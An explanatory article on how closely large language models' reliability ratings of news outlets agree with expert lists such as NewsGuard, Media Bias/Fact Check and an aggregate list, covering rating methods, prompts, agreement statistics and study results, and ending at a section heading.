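# How well language models' ratings of news outlets agree with expert reliability lists

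## What do expert lists of news outlets rate, and how is a model asked to do the same?

Several organisations rate news websites for reliability. NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists as raters, gives each site a score from 0 to 100. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an independent website, labels sites for factual reporting, credibility and political bias. Social scientists use such ratings to measure how much misinformation people see and share. Researchers now also ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to rate news sites. They give a model a site's web address, ask how reliable the site is, and compare the answer with the professional rating.

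The comparison matters in practice because search engines and chatbots use language models to choose and summarise sources. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, warn that a model that judges credibility poorly could amplify bad sources and suppress good ones. Experts do not all measure the same thing, so the meaning of agreement between a model and an expert list depends on what that list measures.

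The ratings in this work apply to news outlets, which are publishers identified by their web address, or domain, such as reuters.com. An expert list is a set of outlet ratings from professional raters or researchers.

### Why raters judge outlets and not articles

Expert lists rate whole outlets because nobody can check every article, although that would be better. Fact-checkers get through only a small fraction of what appears online each day, as Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) note in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. Rating outlets assumes that journalistic standards differ systematically between publishers, so that Reuters will generally produce better material than the conspiracy site Infowars. One rating then covers everything a publisher puts out. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) uses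 NewsGuard's scores because its search results run to millions of pages.

An outlet's record is also available when a social media platform first recommends a post, before any fact-checker has ruled on the post's claim. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the platform X, labels posts by outlet for this reason. The method covers only posts that link to a listed outlet, which were about 2.2% of the records in that study.

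Rating whole outlets is imprecise because it treats everything a publisher produces as equally good, which Lin and colleagues concede is rarely, perhaps never, the case. Low-rated sites often reprint stories from the Associated Press, so a researcher who counts every link to such a site as misinformation will count some accurate reporting. Outlets also change over time. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, handle this by rating an outlet from its dated articles and giving older ones less weight. An article from the outlet's most recent year counts in full, one from the year before counts half, and one from two years before counts a third. The expert lists have no such formula and depend on someone reviewing the outlets again.

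### How NewsGuard reaches its score

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, sets out nine criteria worth 100 points in all.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
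| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard gives an outlet either all the points for a criterion or none. An outlet also gets the points if a criterion does not apply, for example if the criterion concerns advertising and the site carries none. NewsGuard accepts that all-or-nothing scoring makes some scores less precise, but considers partial credit unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites. Some criteria have concrete tests. To pass on corrections, an established outlet must have published at least one in the past year. Other criteria call for judgment, such as the 22-point criterion, which depends on whether a visitor "risks being significantly misled on important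 topics". NewsGuard describes satire sites and platforms that mainly host users' posts, but does not score them.

NewsGuard describes a site that scores below 60 as unreliable. A score from 60 to 74 means "Credible with Exceptions", 75 to 99 means "Generally Credible", and 100 means "High Credibility". NewsGuard used to show a red mark below 60 and a green one from 60 up, until its *Note to Users* announced that readers would see the number instead. Researchers have mostly kept the split at 60, labeling sites below it unreliable and the rest reliable.

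An outlet that fails the two most heavily weighted criteria, on false content and responsible reporting, but passes the other seven scores exactly 60, which counts as reliable. An accurate outlet that hides its owners, editors and authors and doesn't clearly label its advertising loses 25 points and scores 75. Because the score combines accuracy with openness, two outlets can get the same score for very different reasons. Professional outlets also lose five points for leaving out bylines in places where naming journalists would endanger them, which NewsGuard calls a weakness of its own system.

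A NewsGuard analyst examines the site and drafts a written explanation, called a Nutrition Label. If the analyst thinks the site may fail any criterion, NewsGuard contacts the publisher for comment before publishing the rating and includes any response in the label. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the label. A publisher who still disagrees can send a complaint, which NewsGuard posts on its website. NewsGuard calls its criteria apolitical, but critics dispute this.

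### How MBFC assigns its three labels

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) has reviewed 10,808 sources since its launch, according to the running count in its *About This Data*. A review covers at least ten headlines and five full stories, according to its *Methodology* (updated in August 2026), and people make all the scoring decisions. MBFC gives each outlet three labels, and studies of language models do not all use the same one.

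The factual-reporting label comes from a penalty score between 0 and 10, where 0 is best and is the only score rated "Very High". Failed fact checks over the past five years make up 40% of the score, sourcing 25%, transparency 25%, and one-sidedness or omission 10%. In MBFC's worked example, an outlet has penalties of 4, 6, 7 and 6 on those four counts. The weighted sum is 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, which is rated "Mixed" (4.5 to 6.4).

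Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) bases its bias label on a score from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Economic outlook and social values each count for 35% of the score, balance in straight news for 15%, and editorial bias for 15%. Outlets that score between −1.9 and +1.9 are labeled "Least Biased". MBFC says the scale is still fitted mainly to American politics.

The credibility label is a tally of points built on the other two:

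- up to 4 points for factual reporting
- up to 3 points for lack of political bias
- up to 2 points for traffic, plus 1 for an outlet at least ten years old
- a deduction of 1 or 2 points for outlets in countries with limited or no press freedom

Six points or more means High credibility, three to five Medium, and two or fewer Low. Reuters gets 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. Two young outlets with little traffic can get different credibility labels even if MBFC rates both "High" for factual reporting. If one is Least Biased, it scores 3 + 3 = 6 and counts as High credibility. If the other leans clearly left or right, it scores 3 + 1 = 4 and counts as Medium. If a model rated both outlets on accuracy alone, its ratings would match MBFC's factual ratings but not its credibility labels.

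These rules apply to reviews since January 2025. Older ratings that MBFC has not revisited since then reflect an earlier method, as do all MBFC ratings in the research list that Lin and colleagues assembled in 2022.

### Ad Fontes Media and the Iffy index

Ad Fontes Media rates outlets by scoring individual articles. Three analysts, one who identifies as left-leaning, one as centrist and one as right-leaning, read each article, score it for reliability and bias, and compare their scores, which are averaged to give the article's score. The outlet's score is an average of its article scores, weighted so that poor or highly biased articles lower it disproportionately. Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology* does not disclose the exact weights. The company has fully rated over 4,770 sources this way, including podcasts and television programmes.

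The Iffy index is a blacklist that does not grade the sites on it. Its maker, Barrett Golding, collects sites that MBFC rates as Low credibility and also files under conspiracy, pseudoscience or questionable sources. Because the index is based on MBFC's judgments, a model's agreement with both lists does not count as two independent tests. Iffy.news' *Iffy Index of Unreliable Sources* states that political leaning plays no part. This is true of whether a site leans left or right, but its distance from the centre does matter, since MBFC's credibility tally now gives points for being unbiased.

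### How Lin and colleagues combined six sources

No single list covers all the thousands of outlets on which a researcher might want to test a model. In 2023 Lin and colleagues published an aggregate list of 11,520 domains to fill the gap. They drew on the four raters described above and two research sets. Jana Lasser and colleagues compiled one of these sets from problem sites identified by various media and fact-checking organisations. For the other, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked eight professional fact-checkers how much they trusted each of 60 sites.

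| Source | Outlets rated | Share of the 11,520 |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 | 71% |
| Lasser's compilation | 4,767 | 41% |
| MBFC | 3,216 | 28% |
| Iffy index | 1,388 | 12% |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 | 2.5% |
| Eight fact-checkers | 60 | 0.5% |

The team first rescaled every set of ratings to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The Iffy index lists only bad sites, so they gave each listed site a 0 and every other site a 1. Some sources rate more than one quality, and the team included averages and minimums of those ratings as extra columns, for a total of 16.

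Most cells in most columns were empty. The team trained decision trees to predict each missing rating from other sources' ratings, cycling through the columns repeatedly and leaving the real ratings unchanged. In the fact-checkers' column, 60 values are real and 11,460 are estimates. The team produced several filled-in versions and kept the one in which the sources agreed best on average. This choice favours finding consensus, though in simulations with known answers the method recovered the missing values fairly well.

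The last step was principal component analysis, a technique that looks for the single weighted combination of columns that captures as much of their variation as possible. That combination accounted for 68.21% of the variance, and it became the aggregate score. Part of that figure is built in, because several columns are averages or minimums of other columns. The remaining third or so is variation that no common scale of quality captures. (How closely the raters agree with each other is a separate matter, and it affects how high a model could reasonably score.)

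On the resulting scale, Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart 0.30, Infowars 0.05 and the health-conspiracy site Natural News 0.00. Pooling can correct some odd ratings. For example, whatdoesitmean.com received a perfect 1 in the Iffy column because it was missing from that index, but MBFC rated it 0.11 and the fact-checkers rated it 0, and its aggregate score is 0.15. Lin and colleagues point out that pooling cannot remove a bias shared by all the sources. The score also reflects more than accuracy, since some of the columns measure how unbiased an outlet is.

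NewsGuard does not allow others to publish aggregates that include its ratings, so the public version leaves them out. Lin and colleagues report very similar results when the ratings are included. Still, a model that matches the public version matches a combination of five other sources, each of which covers fewer outlets than NewsGuard.

The underlying ratings date from autumn 2022, but researchers still use the list as the ground truth for their predictions. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) divides the list's scores at 0.33 and 0.66 to classify outlets as unreliable, questionable or reliable. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a later combined list, took its approach largely from Lin and colleagues.

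### Two ways to ask a model

The simplest way is a name-only prompt, which gives the model only the outlet's address, with no page text or web search. In the February 2025 version of their study, Yang and Menczer tell the model that it is an assistant for determining the credibility of websites. They ask it to rate a given domain between 0 (very low credibility) and 1 (very high), to return −1 if it has no knowledge of the site, and to add a short explanation. The −1 lets the model abstain, which matters a good deal for obscure outlets. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero.

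GPT-4o (OpenAI's May 2024 version) rated reuters.com 1.0. Its explanation was that Reuters is "a well-established international news organization known for its accurate and unbiased ...", that journalists respect it widely, and that it has a long history of reliable news. The other eight models in the study gave ratings between 0.9 and 1, with nearly the same wording. These ratings agree with the aggregate list's 1.00 and MBFC's ten points. Because the prompt included only the outlet's name and no article to examine, GPT-4o could only base its answer on what its training data contained about Reuters.

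The other way is to give the model the text of the outlet's homepage. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, downloaded the homepages of English-language outlets that NewsGuard had rated and removed scripts, styling and navigation menus. They gave the remaining text to six models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. All six returned usable answers for 2,286 outlets, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

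*Decoding AI Judgment*, a 2025 preprint by Loru, Nudo and colleagues, gives the full wording of the prompt. The model has to call the outlet either "reliable" or "unreliable". The prompt defines neither word, offers no option to abstain, and includes the instruction "Make your judgment solely on the contents of the webpage." The model also places the page's politics on a five-step scale from left to right and lists keywords to justify its answer.

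Neither prompt lets the model work as a NewsGuard analyst does. A homepage may not show whether an outlet corrects its errors or who funds it, and the model cannot call the publisher to ask. The homepage also normally shows the outlet's name, so the model can either follow the instruction or rely on what it already associates with that name. The label alone does not show which it did.

### How to score the agreement

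The two prompts produce different kinds of answer, and researchers score them differently. For ratings between 0 and 1, Yang and Menczer use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It measures whether two raters put the same outlets in the same order. Rank the outlets by the model's ratings, rank them again by the experts', and let d be the difference between an outlet's two ranks. With n outlets and no ties,

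ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two columns of ranks. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are exactly reversed and around 0 when they are unrelated. Outlets often tie when a model answers in steps like 0.8 and 0.9, and each tied outlet gets the average of the ranks the tied group occupies.

Among five outlets, the aggregate list ranks Reuters highest, followed by the New York Times, Fox News, Breitbart and Infowars. If a model swaps the New York Times and Fox News but gets the rest right, two outlets are each one rank out, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A model that keeps the experts' order but rates the outlets 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 has a ρ of 1, even though it gives Infowars ten times the experts' score, because rank correlation does not depend on how generous a rater is. Yang and Menczer chose rank correlation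 because the ratings are far from normally distributed, and because measures that need a cut-off between good and bad outlets would depend on an arbitrary threshold.

With a reliable/unreliable label, someone has already decided where to divide the outlets, and a model can get the label wrong in two ways. The false-alarm rate is the share of outlets the experts call reliable that the model calls unreliable. The miss rate is the share of outlets the experts call unreliable that the model calls reliable. The two rates need to be reported separately because a false alarm penalises a sound publisher, while a miss treats a bad one as reliable.

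Many studies compress both into an F1 score. Choose one label as the target, say "unreliable". Precision is the share of the model's "unreliable" verdicts that the experts share, and recall is the share of the experts' unreliable outlets that the model catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the mix of outlets in the test as well as on the model. Loru and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of 32% for GPT-4o mini against NewsGuard. A model with that rate and a miss rate of 5%, tested on 100 reliable and 100 unreliable outlets, would catch 95 of the unreliable ones and wrongly flag 32 reliable ones, for an F1 of 0.84. With the same error rates on 900 reliable and 100 unreliable outlets, it would still catch 95 but wrongly flag 288, and F1 would drop to 0.39.

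## How closely do model ratings match the expert lists?

Language models give low ratings to most of the outlets that experts call unreliable, but also to many that experts consider reliable. Ratings of the outlets in between vary from model to model. Rank correlations with the expert lists range from about 0.45 for the weakest models on thousands of outlets to above 0.8 on small sets of well-known ones.

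Most of the evidence comes from four studies. Yang and Menczer tested models on thousands of outlets, as did Loru and colleagues. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared three models' ratings with MBFC's for a few dozen well-known outlets. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, looked for a way to get better answers than a plain request gives.

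| Study | Models | Outlets | What the model receives | Expert list | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Menczer | Nine, from OpenAI, Google and Meta | 7,523 | Address | Aggregate list | Average ρ of 0.50 |
| Loru and colleagues | Six, from five developers | 2,286 | Homepage text | NewsGuard | 85–97% of unreliable outlets caught, up to 35% of reliable ones rejected |
| Wenzel Neves and colleagues | Three with downloadable weights | 27 in the US | Name and country | MBFC factual reporting | ρ of 0.80 to 0.84 |
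| Mujahid and colleagues | Five, the newest from 2024 | 4,192, a fifth of them for testing | Address | MBFC factual reporting, in three levels | 33.5–56.5% correct on a plain request, 80.6% with a trained classifier |

### Ranking thousands of outlets by address

Yang and Menczer started with the 11,520 outlets on the aggregate list. To exclude sites that had shut down, they kept only the 7,523 that also appeared in a September 2022 ranking of the world's 5.5 million most popular websites. They sent each outlet's address to nine models with the name-only prompt. Some models gave no rating for outlets they did not recognise, so the main comparison uses the 3,077 outlets that all nine rated.

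| Model | ρ with experts, 3,077 shared outlets | ρ with experts, every outlet the model rated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| o1-mini | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The average on the shared outlets is 0.50. Ignoring ties, this roughly means that, for two outlets picked at random, the model and the experts agree on which is better about two times in three, compared with one time in two for guessing.

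The models agreed with each other much more closely than with the experts. The average ρ between two models was 0.79, which means they would rank about four in five pairs of outlets in the same order. Correlations ranged from 0.60, between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, to 0.90, between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Even the lowest was higher than any model's correlation with the experts on the same outlets. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data, and that companies train their models on much of the same text. If so, a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right, and averaging several models would not remove the errors they share.

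The first version of the study, from 2023, tested only ChatGPT and found a ρ of 0.54, which Mujahid and colleagues also cite. For the 2025 version, Yang and Menczer also ran the older GPT-3.5 through their new procedure and got 0.50, the same as the average of the nine later models. They mention that another research team had tested GPT-3.5 on the same outlets but measured its accuracy at sorting them into reliable and unreliable, rather than a correlation, and got 78.2%. That team's own system, which used web links and social media data, reached 81.9%.

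### Larger models and a reasoning model

Larger models did not reliably do better. Among Meta's Llama models, whose sizes are public, ρ on the shared outlets rose from 0.45 at 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) to 0.53 at 405 billion. Most of that gain came by 70 billion. OpenAI does not publish its models' sizes, but Yang and Menczer infer from price and speed that GPT-4 Turbo is larger than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse than GPT-4o and only 0.02 better than GPT-4o mini.

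The two Google models did about equally well, but they are less informative about the effect of size because the larger one is older. Yang and Menczer call it Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the version identifier they list, gemini-1.0-pro-001, belongs to the previous generation.

Larger models abstain more often, so the correlations in the right-hand column compare models on different sets of outlets. Size appears to help more in that column, where GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both score 0.62, but some of the apparent advantage may come from leaving out unfamiliar outlets.

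OpenAI trained o1-mini to work through a problem in steps before answering, but it tied for the lowest correlation. Yang and Menczer conclude that its reasoning ability did not help it rate outlets, and that more capable future models might not do better either. However, one model from September 2024 is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. In a manual check of 200 outlets, o1-mini also made more outright mistakes than any of the others, such as confusing one organisation with another. A name-only prompt mostly tests what a model remembers, and reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned. A larger reasoning model, or one with web search, might do much better.

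### Sorting homepages into reliable and unreliable

Loru and colleagues gave models homepage text and asked for a verdict instead of a score. They began with 7,715 English-language outlets from NewsGuard's database, all based in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand and with a national or international audience. They ended up with 2,286. Many of the other sites had closed, blocked visitors from some regions or were hard to download automatically. The results may therefore under-represent publishers that protect their pages from scraping.

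The six models rated as unreliable 85 to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They were less consistent on the 1,188 outlets that NewsGuard rates reliable. Llama 4 Maverick rated 35% of these unreliable and GPT-4o mini 32%, while the other four models rated substantially fewer unreliable. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4o mini.

Loru and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble rating reliable outlets because a homepage does not show everything NewsGuard scores. This may be part of the reason, but all six models read the same homepages, so it doesn't explain why two of them rated so many more outlets unreliable than the rest did. Another likely cause is that the prompt doesn't define "reliable", so how strict a model is depends on its training.

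NewsGuard can rate an outlet as reliable even if it fails on false content and responsible reporting. If a model rejects such an outlet, the rejection counts as a false alarm, though many readers would agree with it. It is unclear how many of the 416 rejections are of this kind. The models also rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable outlets.

### Agreement at the extremes, disagreement in the middle

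MBFC had also rated 916 of these outlets, and its three credibility levels show more clearly where the models and experts disagree. Loru and colleagues found that the models often called more than 90% of High-credibility outlets reliable and more than 90% of Low-credibility outlets unreliable. The models differed on the Medium outlets. GPT-4o mini called 75% of them unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash divided them more evenly. In an earlier preprint, which covered three of the models and a slightly different set of outlets, Loru and colleagues reported a 52% to 48% split for Gemini and found that Llama 3.1 405B called 66% of the Medium outlets unreliable.

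When the only choices are "reliable" and "unreliable", neither is the correct answer for an outlet that MBFC rates Medium. MBFC can give an accurate outlet that rating partly because of its political lean, and a model could reasonably put it in either group. Still, a search engine that filtered its sources using GPT-4o mini's verdicts would drop about three-quarters of MBFC's Medium outlets. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it would drop closer to half.

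Mujahid and colleagues asked five models to label each outlet's factual reporting as low, mixed or high from its web address alone, and compared the answers with MBFC's labels. The models handled the mixed label badly. The table shows how many outlets at each MBFC level the two best models labeled correctly.

| MBFC level | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79% | 71% |
| Mixed | 47% | 36% |
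| High | 56% | 53% |

Both models did worst on the mixed outlets, but they also missed nearly half of the high ones. GPT-3.5 rated outlets too low overall. MBFC agreed with 93% of its "high" labels but only 26% of its "low" labels. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-3.5 put about 39% of the outlets in the lowest group, while MBFC put about 14% there. Rank correlation would not detect a general downward shift like this.

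None of the five models agreed with MBFC more often than a rule that always answers "high", which would match MBFC's rating for 57.1% of outlets. Llama 3 70B agreed with MBFC on 56.5% of outlets and GPT-3.5 on 51.0%. The three smaller models (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) agreed on about a third, which is what random guessing among three labels would give.

Accuracy slightly understates how well Llama 3 70B did, though. Its ratings differed from MBFC's by an average of 0.47 of a level, compared with 0.57 for the rule. It also found most of the low-rated outlets, while the rule found none. This makes Llama 3 70B clearly more useful for warning people about bad sources, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

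### Closer agreement on well-known outlets

Wenzel Neves and colleagues found much closer agreement on a small set of prominent outlets. They wanted to compare the models with the public as well as with experts, so they needed outlets that people had rated in surveys. They started with 52 American outlets from a YouGov survey on trust in the news. Of these, 27 also had a survey rating from AllSides, which publishes media bias ratings, and MBFC had reviewed all 27.

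The researchers tested Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, all of which anyone can download. Each prompt gave the outlet's name and country and asked for a label from Media Bias/Fact Check's factual-reporting scale, with a short reason. One version asked the model to "rate" the outlet and another asked for its "opinion". The researchers ran each version ten times in English and ten times in German, then averaged the 40 answers for each outlet.

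The correlation with MBFC was 0.84 for Mixtral, 0.81 for Llama and 0.80 for GPT-OSS. These differences are too small to rank the models. With only 27 outlets, a measured ρ of 0.82 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.92, by a standard approximation. Even the bottom of that range is above the average of 0.50 that Yang and Menczer found, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies. One obvious difference between them is how well known the outlets are, since a model's training data probably contains a lot about any outlet in a national survey.

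Wenzel Neves and colleagues also tested 20 German outlets, and the models did at least as well on them. Of the 47 outlets in the two countries, MBFC rated only two Low or Very Low for factual reporting and 44 High, Mostly Factual or Mixed, so the high correlations don't come from spotting obvious hoax sites. The three models were mostly ordering outlets within the upper and middle part of the scale, where the models in the other studies had trouble. The middle is probably difficult mainly when the outlet is obscure, but 47 outlets are too few to be sure.

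The models' labels were also more spread out than MBFC's, a difference that does not lower a rank correlation. So even with a ρ of 0.84, a model may label an individual outlet differently from MBFC.

The wording of the prompt made no significant difference to accuracy. Its language made little difference, though GPT-OSS was somewhat more accurate on factual reporting in English. When the same question was repeated, 98% of Mixtral's answers matched its most common answer, compared with 95% for Llama and 87% for GPT-OSS, even with the temperature at zero. These figures cover all the questions in the study, including those on political bias. Wenzel Neves and colleagues advise caution about the high correlations because the models may have seen MBFC's ratings during training.

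*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studied how a model that handles both images and text represents news brands. It also found a high correlation (ρ = 0.88) between the model's credibility ratings and MBFC's factual-reporting scores, but for only eight brands. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00, so the true correlation could be lower than any that Yang and Menczer found.

### Does it help to use the fact-checkers' criteria?

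A plain request for a rating doesn't give the model the written criteria that professional raters use. Mujahid and colleagues therefore built prompts from MBFC's methodology, but only to predict an outlet's political leaning. For each of the 16 policy areas in that methodology, including taxes, immigration and gun rights, they defined the left-wing and right-wing positions and asked GPT-3.5 which one the outlet favoured and why.

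BERT, a smaller language model trained on outlets with known MBFC labels, used all of GPT-3.5's answers to classify the outlet as left, centre or right. It was correct for 93.5% of outlets. When the researchers simply asked models for an outlet's leaning, GPT-3.5 was correct 63.6% of the time and the best model, Llama 3 70B, 87.4%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from GPT-3.5's explanations. Accuracy was 90.5% when Mujahid and colleagues kept only the explanations, and 86.9% when they kept only the verdicts of "left" or "right" on the policy areas, which is about the same as Llama 3 70B's accuracy with one plain question. The explanations presumably contain details that a one-word verdict leaves out, such as how strongly an outlet holds a position.

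For factual reporting, Mujahid and colleagues wrote 18 questions. Seven asked whether the outlet favoured a particular public figure or country, such as Trump, Putin or Germany. Five asked about its stance on topics like climate change and abortion, and only six were about factual accuracy. They turned GPT-3.5's answers into weighted word counts and used these to train a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to predict MBFC's label. They trained it on 80% of the outlets and tested it on the other 20%.

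This raised accuracy to 80.6%, from 51.0% for a plain request to the same model. The average error fell from 0.62 of a level to 0.21. The model still did less well in the middle of the scale, with an F1 of 0.68 for mixed outlets and 0.69 for low ones, against 0.90 for high ones.

The classifier was trained on MBFC's verdicts on more than 3,000 outlets, while a model answering a plain request is given none. It could learn, for example, that MBFC tends to give low ratings to outlets that GPT-3.5 describes as favouring Putin, without any information about how accurate those outlets are. The gain therefore doesn't show that GPT-3.5 becomes a much better judge when asked better questions. The main results don't separate the effect of the 18 questions from the effect of the training. Training the same classifier on GPT-3.5's answers to a single plain question would show how much each contributes.

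Mujahid and colleagues also gave the models summaries of five recent articles from each outlet, asked for a label after each one, and took the most common answer. Llama 3 70B reached 68% accuracy and GPT-3.5 reached 58%. They report an improvement of about 12 percentage points over giving only the outlet's name, but the two tests do not seem to use the same outlets. The published precision and recall for the article test are consistent with a sample of 100 outlets, split almost equally between low, mixed and high. Always choosing the most common label would be right only about a third of the time on that sample, compared with 57.1% on the main one, so the articles may have helped more than the 12 points suggest.

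Eldifrawi and colleagues later adapted the method to MBFC's five factual-reporting levels and tested it on 300 outlets. It classified 84.9% of them correctly, but its average F1 across the five levels was only 0.68. Because that average weights every level equally, the gap suggests that the method did worse on the less common levels. Most of its errors were on the 30 newest outlets, which would have appeared rarely or never in a model's training data.

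### Models released since these studies

The newest model in the four studies is GPT-OSS 120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. There appears to be no published comparison of any model released in 2026 with NewsGuard, MBFC or the aggregate list, so it is unclear how well current models rate outlets. They are far more capable in general, but given the 2024 results for larger models, they may not be much better at this task.

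The nearest recent test is about a related skill. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) wanted to grade the sources that chatbots cite in answers about the news. Their team at Forum AI, which builds evaluations of AI systems, asked experts to define what makes a good source. The experts settled on six types of source: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial and informal. They also marked outlets under state control, such as the Russian broadcaster RT, and devised a formula that combines source type and state control into a score.

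Goldfarb and colleagues then asked two AI coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to design their own scoring systems. The agents received a short description of the task and some example answers with their citations, but not the experts' standards or labels. After one round of revision, the researchers compared the systems' scores with the experts' judgments on about 150 citations. They also tested a version of the Claude Code system that used the experts' standards.

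| System | ρ with experts on the order of sources | Agreement on bad sources (Cohen's κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Codex alone | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Claude Code with expert standards | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Without the standards, Claude Code was barely better than chance at identifying the sources the experts considered bad.

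These low scores don't necessarily mean that the agents misjudge news outlets. The experts' scheme depends largely on the type of source, and an agent could hardly guess how a particular panel would rank think tanks against newspapers. The project also had its own definition of a bad source, which included sources writing outside their main area of competence. The system with expert standards had a further advantage because the team had refined it using about 230 citations that experts had already labeled. As in Mujahid and colleagues' work, agreement rose when the system had access to the raters' own judgments. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the written standards from that of the refinement.

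*NewsBench*, a companion paper by Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), names GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, as the model behind their source-quality judge. With the experts' standards in its instructions, the model identified the type of source with an F1 of 0.81 and state-controlled outlets with an F1 of 0.97. This shows that a fairly recent model can apply a detailed scheme it is given. But the scheme puts Reuters and a careless tabloid in the same journalistic category, so a high score doesn't show that the model can rank the two by reliability.

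## What level of agreement should count as high?

Expert lists don't match each other perfectly, so we shouldn't expect a model to match any one of them perfectly. Lin and colleagues compared six expert sources in pairs and found rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.90. Both main results for language models fall within that range, with an average of 0.50 on 3,077 outlets and 0.80 to 0.84 on 27 well-known American outlets.

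### How far experts agree with each other

Some of the low correlations between experts probably come from the format of the ratings. The Iffy index only separates blacklisted sites, about 12% of the full list, from the rest. Even a rater who ranked every blacklisted site below every other site would have a ρ of only about 0.56 with the index.

But sources that give graded scores also disagree, sometimes completely. These are real ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

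| Outlet | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Lasser's compilation | Eight fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

MBFC gives the Washington Post and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the same score, 0.75. The fact-checkers gave the Post the top score and Common Dreams almost the lowest. A model that rated Common Dreams at 0.7 would be close to MBFC and far from the fact-checkers, and no statistic can determine which of them it should have matched.

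Lin and colleagues give MBFC's and the fact-checkers' ratings for 12 example outlets, including these five. Across the 12, ρ between the two sources is 0.78. The examples are hand-picked, so that figure is weak evidence about the full lists, but it shows that two sources can have a high ρ and still disagree completely about a particular outlet.

Experts don't seem to agree much better about prominent sites. When Lin and colleagues gave more weight to sites that rank highly on the web, the correlations between sources hardly changed. (They ran this check on the filled-in ratings, which include estimates.)

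The correlations between experts are also based on very different numbers of outlets. NewsGuard shares 1,691 outlets with MBFC, 264 with Ad Fontes Media and only 44 with the fact-checkers. A correlation between two experts on a few dozen outlets is therefore not a fair standard for a model that has rated thousands. A better test would use a single set of outlets to check whether the model agrees with each expert as closely as the experts agree with each other.

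### The same cut-off means different things on different lists

Raters also differ in how harsh they are. This doesn't affect rank correlation, but it does affect any study that divides outlets into good and bad. When Lin and colleagues applied NewsGuard's threshold of 60 points, or 0.60, to other lists, 80% of the sites on the fact-checkers' list fell below it, compared with 29% of those on Ad Fontes Media's.

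Much of that difference comes from which sites are on each list. The fact-checkers rated 20 mainstream outlets, 22 hyperpartisan ones and 18 that publish fake news, so most of their list was likely to score badly. But they also rated the same outlets more harshly. Of the 12 example outlets, MBFC puts six below 0.60 and the fact-checkers put nine. The extra three are HuffPost, Common Dreams and the Chicago Tribune, and NewsGuard rates the Tribune at 0.92. If a researcher applies the usual threshold to both lists, a model that calls the Tribune reliable agrees with NewsGuard but not with the fact-checkers.

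### Correcting for unreliable ratings

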